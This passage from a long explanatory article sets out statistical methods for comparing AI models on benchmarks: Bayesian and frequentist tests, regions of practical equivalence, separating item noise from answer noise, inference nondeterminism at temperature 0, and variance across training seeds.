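The probability that B is better by any amount is 0.96. The middle 95% of the draws, called the 95% credible interval, runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, the same as the paired confidence interval. Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap, given the model and the prior.

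Williams describes this model as a Bayesian McNemar's test. As in the ordinary version, only the discordant items affect which system is more likely to be better. Let φ = θ_B/(θ_A + θ_B) be the share of disagreements that B would win in the long run. Its posterior is a Beta(46, 31) distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred near 0.60 with 96% of its area above one half.

Pairing helps a Bayesian comparison as much as any other. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a credible interval for each model's score and advises against declaring a winner when the intervals overlap. With one answer per item, that rule would be too strict for the same reason that the usual check for overlapping error bars is.

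### Better, equivalent or undecided

Benavoli and his co-authors set a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of gaps too small to matter. For classifiers, they suggest 1 point either side of zero. If at least 95% of the posterior lies above the range, one system is practically better, and if at least 95% lies below it, the other is. If at least 95% lies inside the range, the two are practically equivalent. Otherwise the comparison is undecided, as it is for A and B.

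The 95% threshold can be derived from the losses assigned to the possible decisions. Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for no verdict and 20 for a wrong verdict. A verdict with probability *p* of being right then has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *p*), which is below 1 only when *p* is above 0.95. If a wrong verdict were only five times as bad as no verdict, the threshold would be 0.80, and the 0.87 in the example would be enough to declare B practically better.

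Showing that two systems are equivalent takes a lot of data. If 15% of items are discordant, the benchmark needs about 5,800 items for 95% of the posterior to fit within 1 point of zero, even when the two systems get exactly the same score. A benchmark of 500 items is therefore too small to show that A and B are equivalent by this standard.

The verdict also depends on the width of the range. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) reports a comparison of two models that combine several kinds of data. As the range widened from 0.5 to 1 to 2 points, the probability that one model was practically better fell from 0.64 to 0.30 to 0.04. The probability of equivalence rose from 0.28 to 0.95, although the posterior stayed the same. Anyone who chooses the range after seeing the posterior can therefore choose the verdict. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses a range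 of 0.01 on its own metrics with the same 0.95 threshold, and calls cases that don't reach the threshold unresolved.

*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) points out that practical equivalence isn't transitive. If A is 0.8 points behind B and B is 0.8 points behind C, a large enough benchmark will show that each neighbouring pair is equivalent but that C is practically better than A.

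### A worked comparison

Williams applied the Bayesian McNemar's test to sentences that mix two languages. Each item pairs a sentence that somebody actually produced with a copy in which the switch between languages comes at a different place, and the system has to pick the original. The contestants were a graph neural network, which works on a network of linked elements, and a large language model. They competed on 11 language pairs, two of which show how the verdicts can differ:

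| | Danish–English | Turkish–English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items | 1,000 | 216 |
| Only the graph network right | 198 | 30 |
| Only the language model right | 159 | 64 |
| McNemar's test, p-value | 0.045 | 0.0007 |
| Graph network practically better | 0.571 | 0.000 |
| Practically equivalent | 0.429 | 0.004 |
| Language model practically better | 0.000 | 0.996 |

The graph network's lead in Danish is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the Bayesian analysis is inconclusive. Turkish is the only one of the 11 pairs for which Williams could conclude that one system is better. A researcher using p-values with a standard correction for 11 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/11, or 0.0045, would reach the same conclusions about Danish and Turkish.

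The Danish result depends heavily on how Williams defined practical equivalence. Two systems count as practically equivalent if each wins between about 45% and 55% of their disagreements. Since the systems disagreed on 36% of the Danish items, this allows a gap of up to about 3.5 points either way. With a limit of 1 point, the probability that the graph network is practically better would be 0.94 instead of 0.57.

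A range defined on disagreements can lead to the opposite conclusion from one defined on the gap in accuracy. Suppose two systems disagree on 100 of 10,000 items and split them 75 to 25. Under Williams's rule, the winner counts as practically better because it wins three quarters of the disagreements. But the gap in accuracy is only half a percentage point, so the systems are practically equivalent under a range of 1 percentage point. For someone choosing a product, the gap in accuracy is usually more useful.

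### Graded scores and overlapping training sets

Partial-credit scores need a different model, such as the Bayesian t-test, which assumes that the paired differences come from a normal distribution with unknown mean Δ and unknown spread. With a prior that favours no particular values, the posterior for Δ is a t-distribution centred on the observed gap *m*, with a scale of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences. The ordinary paired t-test uses the same curve, so its confidence interval is identical to the Bayesian credible interval.

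Training sets overlap in cross-validation, so the correlated Bayesian t-test widens the posterior with Nadeau and Bengio's correction. For ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation, the corrected scale is about 3.5 times *s*/√*n*. The correlation between the gaps can't be estimated from the data, so the Bayesian test relies on the same approximation as the non-Bayesian corrected test.

On the anneal data set, AODE beat naive Bayes by an average of 1.94 points, and the gaps had a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The corrected scale is 0.55 points, and the p-value is 0.0007, which is strong evidence against a gap of zero. But the probability that AODE is better by more than 1 point, enough to matter, is only about 0.95, which barely passes.

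Benavoli and colleagues ran both kinds of test on every pair of five classifiers, which made 540 comparisons on the 54 data sets:

| Ordinary test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

When both methods identified a better system, they always agreed on which one it was. For 57 of the significant results, though, the Bayesian analysis was either inconclusive or showed the two systems to be equivalent. It found 74 equivalences, which an ordinary test can't establish, and more than half of them came from comparing a decision tree with a slightly modified version of the same algorithm.

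### A p-value of 0.1 and a probability of 0.96

The same 500 items give a p-value of about 0.1 and a 96% probability that B is better. These figures may seem to conflict, in large part because the p-value includes results in both directions, whereas the 96% concerns only one.

The two numbers are closely related. The posterior probability that A is better equals the probability that 76 tosses of a fair coin give at least 46 heads, which is 0.0423. This is exactly half of 0.0846, the two-sided p-value from the mid-p version of McNemar's test. Half the exact test's p-value is 0.053. This equals the posterior probability that A is better under a prior that adds one imaginary item for A alone and none for B alone. Bowyer and colleagues cite a similar result that Altham published in 1969 for two separate samples. Fisher's exact test matches a Bayesian analysis with a highly conservative prior,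 which helps explain why its intervals are wider than necessary.

Whether the two camps would decide differently depends on their rules:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---:|---|
| Exact McNemar's test at 5% | p = 0.105 | Not significant |
| Over 95% probability that B is better | 0.958 | B better |
| Over 95% probability that B is better by more than 1 point | 0.87 | Undecided |

The second rule differs from the first mainly in being more lenient. If A and B were equally good, a researcher who named a winner whenever either system had a 95% probability of being better would be wrong about 10% of the time. With a range of practical equivalence, which both Benavoli and Williams recommend, the Bayesian result is as inconclusive as the significance test. A customer who must choose between the two today, at the same price, should take B under either approach.

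### How much depends on the prior

The answer depends on the prior, which is a common objection to Bayesian methods. The uniform prior implies that gaps between systems have a standard deviation of about 32 points, but rival systems are usually much closer than that. Suppose a researcher instead expects gaps like this one to follow a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated gap then shrinks from 3.0 to 1.7 points, the probability that B is better falls from 0.96 to 0.91, and the probability that B is better by more than 1 point falls from 0.87 to 0.71.

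A prior that allows for exact equality changes the answer much more. If a researcher gives a probability of one half to the two systems being exactly equal and spreads the rest as before, the posterior probability of equality is 0.61, so the 45 to 30 split is slight evidence for equality. Two copies of one model under different names would be exactly equal, and some changes to a prompt may make almost no difference. Benavoli and his co-authors would reject this prior, however, because they hold that exact equality never occurs.

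Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars. They say that a more informative prior could narrow the error bars, but that researchers rarely have reliable information to base one on. The prior matters less with more data. In one analysis across all 54 data sets, Benavoli and colleagues moved the imaginary data set that represented their prior from one extreme to the other, and the probability that AODE was practically better than naive Bayes changed only from 0.89 to 0.90.

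No prior can make up for a poor sample or an unsuitable score. The 0.96 holds only if the 500 items are independent draws from the population that matters, and it applies to the two trained models, not to the procedures that produced them. Williams gives an example of a misleadingly confident posterior. In a task of detecting whether a mouse was visible, classifiers were scored on the probabilities they gave to the right answers, and the posterior probability that logistic regression was practically better than a support vector machine was 1.0. But the support vector machine's outputs were poorly calibrated as probabilities, and after a standard adjustment to all the classifiers, the comparison was undecided.

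### Error rates and equivalence tests

Defenders of significance tests value them because they limit how often researchers announce differences that don't exist. A laboratory that tries hundreds of changes a year may care more about that rate than about the probability for any one result. Williams, following the statistician Andrew Gelman and others, replies that false positives matter little if no difference is ever exactly zero. The range of practical equivalence also gives some protection against them. With two equally good systems and 500 items like those in the example, the rule with a 1-point range would name a winner about 3% of the time, and with 5,000 items it would almost never do so.

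Many objections to p-values are objections to reporting them alone. A confidence interval shows the size of the gap without a prior. An ordinary test can also use 1 point instead of zero as its null value. In the example, this gives a one-sided p-value of 0.12, close to the 0.13 posterior probability that B's lead is 1 point or less.

Frequentists can establish equivalence too. In the two one-sided tests procedure, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as some margin, in either direction. The researcher rejects it if the gap is significantly above the lower margin and significantly below the upper one. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. For A and B, that interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the test doesn't show equivalence within 1 point.

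Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, tested whether Bayesian or frequentist methods are better at detecting equivalence. An earlier simulation had favoured Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Campbell and Gustafson repeated it with 25,000 data sets in each of 1,836 scenarios, after adjusting the methods to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. The Bayes factor, the ROPE procedure and the best frequentist test then detected real equivalence almost equally often, and the width of the prior made no visible difference. The two one-sided tests did worse only when the samples or the margins were small. The simulations used two separate groups with normally distributed scores, but Campbell and Gustafson expect similar results in other settings.

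Without that adjustment, the ROPE procedure with its usual 95% threshold falsely claimed equivalence far less than 5% of the time, while Bayes factors with the usual thresholds of 3 or 10 did so more than 60% of the time in some scenarios. The running example shows how Bayes factors can lead to such claims. Under the uniform prior, a gap within 1 point has a probability of only 0.03, and the data raise it to 0.12. The odds rise about fourfold, which means a Bayes factor of about 4. A researcher who accepts any hypothesis with a Bayes factor above 3 would therefore declare A and B equivalent, even though B has an 87% probability of being better by more than 1 point.

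Campbell and Gustafson conclude that simulations can't settle which approach is better, because each can imitate the other at any given sample size. They find that the real difference appears as the sample grows, when a frequentist keeps the same 5% threshold but someone using Bayes factors in effect demands stronger evidence. Suppose a gap is just significant at the 5% level, and the alternative to exact equality is the uniform prior. With 75 discordant items, the Bayes factor is about 1, so the data favour neither hypothesis. With 7,500, the same p-value corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 10 to 1 in favour of equality, because the estimated gap is tiny compared with the gaps expected under the prior.

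## Does the noise come from the items or from the answers?

The 3-point gap in the running example has a standard error of 1.73 points. Part of that error comes from the choice of 500 items, and part from having only one answer to each item from each system. An evaluator can reduce the error by adding items or by collecting more answers to the same items. Which is better depends on how large the two parts are, and researchers who have measured them disagree.

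### Splitting the variance

Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the probabilities that systems A and B get item *i* right on any one attempt. The expected paired difference on that item is *d*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ, and the true gap δ is the average of *d*ᵢ over all possible items. The paired difference from a single attempt, *D*ᵢ, misses the true gap for two reasons:

*D*ᵢ − δ = (*D*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) + (*d*ᵢ − δ)

The first bracket is luck in the answers, and the second is the effect of having drawn this item and not another. Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance. The cross term disappears because luck in the answers averages zero on every item. What remains is the law of total variance:

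Var(*D*) = Var(*d*ᵢ) + average of [*a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ)]

The first term is the item part and the second is the answer part. Pairing shrinks only the item part. If the same items are hard for both systems, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ rise and fall together, so their difference varies little. But the randomness in A's answer to an item is independent of the randomness in B's, so the answer parts of the two systems add.

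If each system answers every item *K* times and the evaluator averages the marks, the luck averages out and the choice of items does not:

SE(gap) = √((item part + answer part/*K*) / *n*)

The total in the example is 0.149. Suppose that 0.100 of it is answer noise, which leaves 0.049 for the items.

| Answers per item | Standard error | 3-point gap in standard errors | Minimum detectable gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
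| 1 | 1.73 points | 1.7 | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 1.41 points | 2.1 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 1.18 points | 2.6 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 1.09 points | 2.8 | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0.99 points | 3.0 | 2.8 points |

Five answers per item would make the gap significant if it stayed at 3 points. If the answer part were only 0.030, five answers would reduce the standard error only to 1.58 points, and the same gap would still not be significant.

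One answer per item can't show which assumption is right. The 75 discordant items might be ones on which one system always succeeds and the other always fails, in which case asking again would change nothing. They might equally have come from 150 items on which both systems succeed half the time, since two such systems disagree on about half of those items. The systems would then be equally good, and more answers per item would shrink the gap toward zero.

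Gaps do sometimes disappear when the tasks are run again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compares two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. One led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. When Jarmak ran every task three times with each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, because the original gap had come from one bad attempt by the other configuration.

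### Estimating the two parts from a few answers

An evaluator needs at least two answers per item to estimate how much of the noise comes from the items and how much from the answers. With only a few answers per item, the obvious calculation is biased in two places.

The observed share of right answers on an item, *p̂*, fits those answers more closely than the true probability does, so *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) underestimates their variance on average. Multiplying it by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of answers per item, corrects this. With two answers per item, the uncorrected estimate is on average half the true variance.

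Second, an average of a few answers still contains some luck, which inflates the estimate of the item part. With five answers per item in the example, the differences between the two systems' item averages would have a variance of about 0.069. Of this, 0.020 is leftover answer noise (0.100/5), and subtracting it gives the true item part of 0.049. Testing more items doesn't remove the bias, because every item contributes to it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, treating the result from 1,000 answers per problem as the truth. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimate of the item part was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

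The subtraction is only for estimating how much of the noise comes from the items and how much from the answers. The standard error of the gap should use the full 0.069, because the measured gap still includes the leftover luck.

Treating all the answers as independent is a worse mistake. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each. Pooling a model's 495 results as if they came from 495 problems gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems, because it counted differences in difficulty between the problems as chance.

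### Answer noise is usually larger, once the items are paired

Wang collected millions of item-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Using an "all-pairs" method, Wang calculated the paired standard error on each benchmark for every pair of models, except pairs so far apart that nobody would doubt the difference. Where a model had answered the same item several times, Wang also separately calculated the noise from the items and the noise from the answers.

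The first is that the total paired variance is predictable. For two models of similar accuracy *p*, it is close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's marks. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would be twice that, so this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the marks of two typical models.

The rule helps readers who have only the published percentages. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the 122 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, so the rule gives a variance of 0.248 and a standard error of about 4.5 points. Its lead of 2.5 points over Claude Opus 5.5 is little more than half a standard error. The rule is approximate. For the running example it gives a standard error of 2.05 points, higher than the actual 1.73, because A and B agree more often than typical pairs do.

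Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which two systems have the same probability of success, *u*, on each item, and *u* follows a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution across items. Most items are then either very easy or very hard, and the average of 2*u*(1 − *u*) is exactly *p*(1 − *p*). But the model has no paired item noise, because both systems have identical probabilities. Its good fit to the total therefore can't show that answer noise is the larger part, and repeated answers are needed to show that.

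Wang's second finding, which rests on such answers, is that the answer part usually exceeds the item part at ordinary settings. On MATH500, the standard error due to items was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, the item error was about a sixth of the answer error, and Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per item would let a researcher detect differences about a quarter as large as with one answer.

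For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for models that solve half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

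Pairing and averaging reduce the noise by about the same amount, but using both reduces it much more than using only one, because pairing alone leaves the noise in the answers and averaging alone leaves the noise from differences in item difficulty.

The same combination settled a comparison between two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether a repair works. Researchers often plot such scores during training and trust a difference if the two curves stay apart. But every point on a training curve uses the same items, so its fluctuations don't reflect item noise, and two curves could stay apart merely because the items suit one model. Wang's paired analysis of a single point on the curves put the gap at 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each item's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. If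 the gap itself doesn't change, averaging five results can multiply the figure by at most √5, or 2.24. Here it roughly doubled, which suggests that very little of the noise came from the items. When item noise is that small, judging by the curves is reasonable.

### One error bar per system

Pairing gives a standard error for each pair of systems, which is awkward for a leaderboard with one error bar per system. Some leaderboards, including the chatbot ranking Chatbot Arena, have therefore compared every system with one fixed baseline. Wang points out that the resulting error bars can be badly wrong. Suppose two similar systems each disagree with the baseline on 150 of 500 items, but with each other on only 15. Each system's gap from the baseline has a standard error of about 2.4 points, but the gap between the two systems has a standard error of less than 0.8. A reader who used the error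 bars from the baseline comparisons would dismiss real differences between the two.

This is possible in theory, but Wang found almost no cases of it among actual language models. The total noise depended so little on which two models were compared that a single error bar for each level of accuracy worked well.

### Exceptions and an opposing measurement

Some results don't fit Wang's pattern. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their marks are nearly independent and the total noise is higher than the rule predicts. Two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were outliers because one had filtered the other's output instead of generating its own answers. All the data came from tasks marked right or wrong, so the findings may not hold for graded scores.

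The most important exception is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the items at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Zhou and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.3, far more of the noise came from the items than from the answers. For 80% of the problems, on average, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose answers varied most. The researchers caution that repetition could help more at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

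Temperature is only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues measured the noise in each model's own score, which includes all the variation in difficulty that pairing would cancel. The item part was 0.188 for GPT-4.1 and 0.203 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the answer part was 0.055 and 0.041 respectively. For the gap between the two models, the answer part of the noise is the sum of their answer parts, 0.096, but the item part depends on how strongly their success probabilities correlate across problems. It would be 0.196 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.039 with a correlation of 0.9. Answer noise is the larger part whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.75, which is plausible for two models from one developer. Repeating each problem could therefore help a great deal in comparing two models, even if it hardly helps in measuring one model's score.

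### Agents that take many steps

An agent that uses tools makes many choices before it finishes a task, and one unlucky choice can affect everything after it. To see how much scores vary, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, combined three models with two scaffolds (also called harnesses) at two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

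Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations, which are a better guide because a range grows with the number of runs, were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. If two equally good agents are each run once, and each has a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Their scores would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six.

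Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts are for comparing agents on the same 500 tasks. If the claim were about new tasks, and item noise were as large as in the running example, the smallest detectable gap would be about 3 points even with 36 runs per agent.

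In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues seemed to show that repeated results on fixed items vary little. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights, so the variation came from training runs and not from repeated answers by one model. On 13 benchmarks, they compared the standard deviation across seeds with the 95% interval for a single score. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation was 0.21 points and the interval extended 0.93 points either side of the score. On HumanEval, the figures were 1.1 and 4.0 points.

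That comparison is between one standard deviation and nearly two standard errors. When the interval is divided by 1.96 to put both on the same scale, the variation between seeds is larger on five of the 13 benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics test MATH. The intervals were also unpaired, which made them wider than a comparison of two models needs. Madaan and colleagues recognised that the smaller, seed-based figure was closer to what a researcher would need to compare two training mixtures.

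### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

At temperature 0, a model always picks the token it rates most probable, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at the temperatures the models' developers recommend:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature, mean ± SD | Temperature 0, mean ± SD |
|---|---:|---:|
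| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation rose in four of the six rows and fell in none, but ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

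The variation arises because computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to this. Willison (2025) highlights in a summary that the load on the server changes from moment to moment, and the batch size changes with it. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first, and the model then continues from a different text.

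Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a task in Django, a program for building websites. Two attempts by the same model at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. In the first attempt, the model then looked in one file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two attempts first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in a long attempt.

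Rounding has fewer chances to change a short answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats temperature 0 as nearly deterministic, on the grounds that the remaining variation affects only the few items where a model gives two options almost equal probability. An agent that produces thousands of tokens is likely to encounter such a near-tie on almost every task. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0.

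Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical answers either, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the arithmetic behind their probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone to rule out batching as the cause, and still found differences between answers computed from scratch and answers that reused stored results from earlier requests. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

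Engineers can make the output repeatable, but this can slow processing. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical ones after rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this method reduced processing speed by about 61.5% in its first version and 34% in a later one. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the sizes of the batches, and reports speeds 15% to 324% higher than with the batch-invariant method. Calculating with more digits also makes the output more repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation between different types and numbers of processors.

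Even perfectly repeatable answers would not make a comparison more precise. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ordinary sampling, the variance of its score on a question is 1/4, of which 1/12 is item noise and 1/6 is answer noise. At temperature 0, the model is always right where its probability was above one half and always wrong elsewhere. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now item noise. Averaging many answers to each question could reduce the variance to 1/12 with ordinary sampling, but would not reduce it at temperature 0. CRUXEval shows much the same exchange of answer noise for item noise in practice.

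Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the probabilities in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0. DeepSWE-preview's scores instead fell by 11 and 15 points. Someone who will use a model at temperature 1 learns little from its score at temperature 0, so Miller advises leaving the setting alone and averaging more answers. When a model answers in a single token, an evaluator can do better still by using the probability of the right token as the score. This gives the same result as unlimited sampling but requires only one answer.

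### Dividing a budget between items and attempts

If new items cost nothing and only answers cost money, one answer per item is always best. A budget of *T* answers from each system covers *T*/*K* items, so the variance of the gap is

(*K* × item part + answer part) / *T*

which rises with *K*. In the example, 2,500 answers from each system would give a standard error of 1.18 points if spent on five attempts at 500 items, but 0.77 points if spent on 2,500 different items. This is true however large the answer noise is, because a new item also brings new luck.

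Good items are seldom free. Experts have to write them, check them and keep them out of training data. Suppose each new item costs *c*(item) and one answer from each system costs *c*(answer). The variance for a given budget is then proportional to

(item part + answer part/*K*) × (*c*(item) + *K* × *c*(answer))

Multiplying this out leaves one term that grows with *K* and one that shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

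*K* = √((answer part / item part) × (*c*(item) / *c*(answer)))

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for a single model. With the running example's split between item noise and answer noise, five answers per item is best when a new item costs about 12 times as much as a pair of answers. The single scores that Zhou and colleagues measured had far less answer noise, so five attempts per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as an answer. The exact number of attempts matters little. If a problem cost ten times as much as that, using five attempts would widen the interval by only 1.3% compared with the best number, and if it cost a tenth as much, by 9%.

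Most evaluators use somebody else's benchmark and can't add more items of the same kind, so their main way to improve precision is to collect more answers per item. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected variance for his assumptions, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8. More answers can't bring the corrected figure below about 5.7, because the number of questions is fixed.

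Other ways of spending the evaluation budget may work better than plain repetition. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, so its procedure adds items first and, when those run out, different wordings of the prompt. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between testing different tasks and repeating selected ones. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

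### When repeated attempts change the question

Averaging gives a more precise estimate of how often a system's answer is right, which is still the quantity that matters for a product that gives each customer one answer. But the narrower interval describes the expected gap, and a customer who uses each system once will see more variation. If B really is 3 points better in the running example, it would still score lower than A in about 4% of single runs on 500 new items.

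Averaging can be misleading when the user can combine answers. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which A is right 60% of the time and B 61%. One answer to each question isn't enough to tell the two apart, since the gap has a standard error of 7 points. With enough answers to each question, we can be certain that B is better on average. But a user who takes the majority of many answers to each question will get all 100 right with either system.

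The ranking can reverse when the user can make several attempts and check the answers, for example by running tests on a program. In another of Wang's examples, A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, B leads by 50% to 10%. If one success per problem is enough, A overtakes B at seven attempts and eventually solves everything.

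The metric pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed, which matters more to someone who needs a dependable system. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five attempts and 15.5% on all five. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that taking the best of three attempts at office tasks raised the scores of four models by about 8 points on average. A developer who reports the best of three attempts for its own system and a single attempt for a rival's could therefore report a lead of about 8 points even if the two systems were identical.

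## Do training runs really differ, and does sharing seeds help?

Suppose a developer trains two models with B's procedure, changing only the seed, and they score 73.0% and 71.8% on the 500 items. The first model isn't necessarily better. In the running example, scores from one procedure have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but that figure describes results on 500 particular items, and the two models might do equally well on new ones. If so, keeping the best of several runs gains nothing, and a test on one pair of models can provide more evidence about their training procedures than the spread across repeated runs suggests.

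### Lucky runs on new images

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), the models averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The best runs scored above 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

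Jordan then split the test images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. The high-scoring runs had happened to get certain images right, but they were no better at classifying images in general.

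Success on one image is also nearly independent of success on another. In one pair, 36.2% of the models classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two were independent, 21.97% of the models would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than 2 percentage points.

### How equally good models get different scores

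Let *p*ᵢ be the share of runs that get item *i* right, and let *X*ᵢ be 1 if a particular run gets it right and 0 if not. The run's score is the average of *X*ᵢ over *N* items, so its variance from run to run is

Var(score) = [sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + sum of Cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) over all *i* ≠ *j*] / *N*²

The first sum is luck on each item separately. The covariances are positive when a run that gets one item right is more likely than other runs to get another right, as a generally better model would be. If errors on different items are independent, the covariances are zero, which leaves

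Var(score) = sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *N*²

For the 64-epoch models, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that the models' true accuracy, meaning accuracy over all images of the same kind, has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. In 1,000 training runs on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test images and 0.034 points in true accuracy.

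In the running example, independent errors would produce the whole 1.2-point standard deviation if *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) averaged 0.072. Two runs of the same procedure would then disagree on twice that share of items, about 72 of the 500, close to the 75 on which A and B disagree. This variation shrinks as the benchmark grows. With 5,000 such items, the standard deviation would fall to 0.4 points, but a real difference between models would remain.

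Jordan also explains why some variation in test-set scores is unavoidable. Neural networks trained repeatedly tend to be calibrated as a group, so that of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. For tasks with two classes, Jordan proves that the error rates of equally good models with this property have a variance of about the error rate divided by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of test examples. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

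### Why a procedure seems to beat itself

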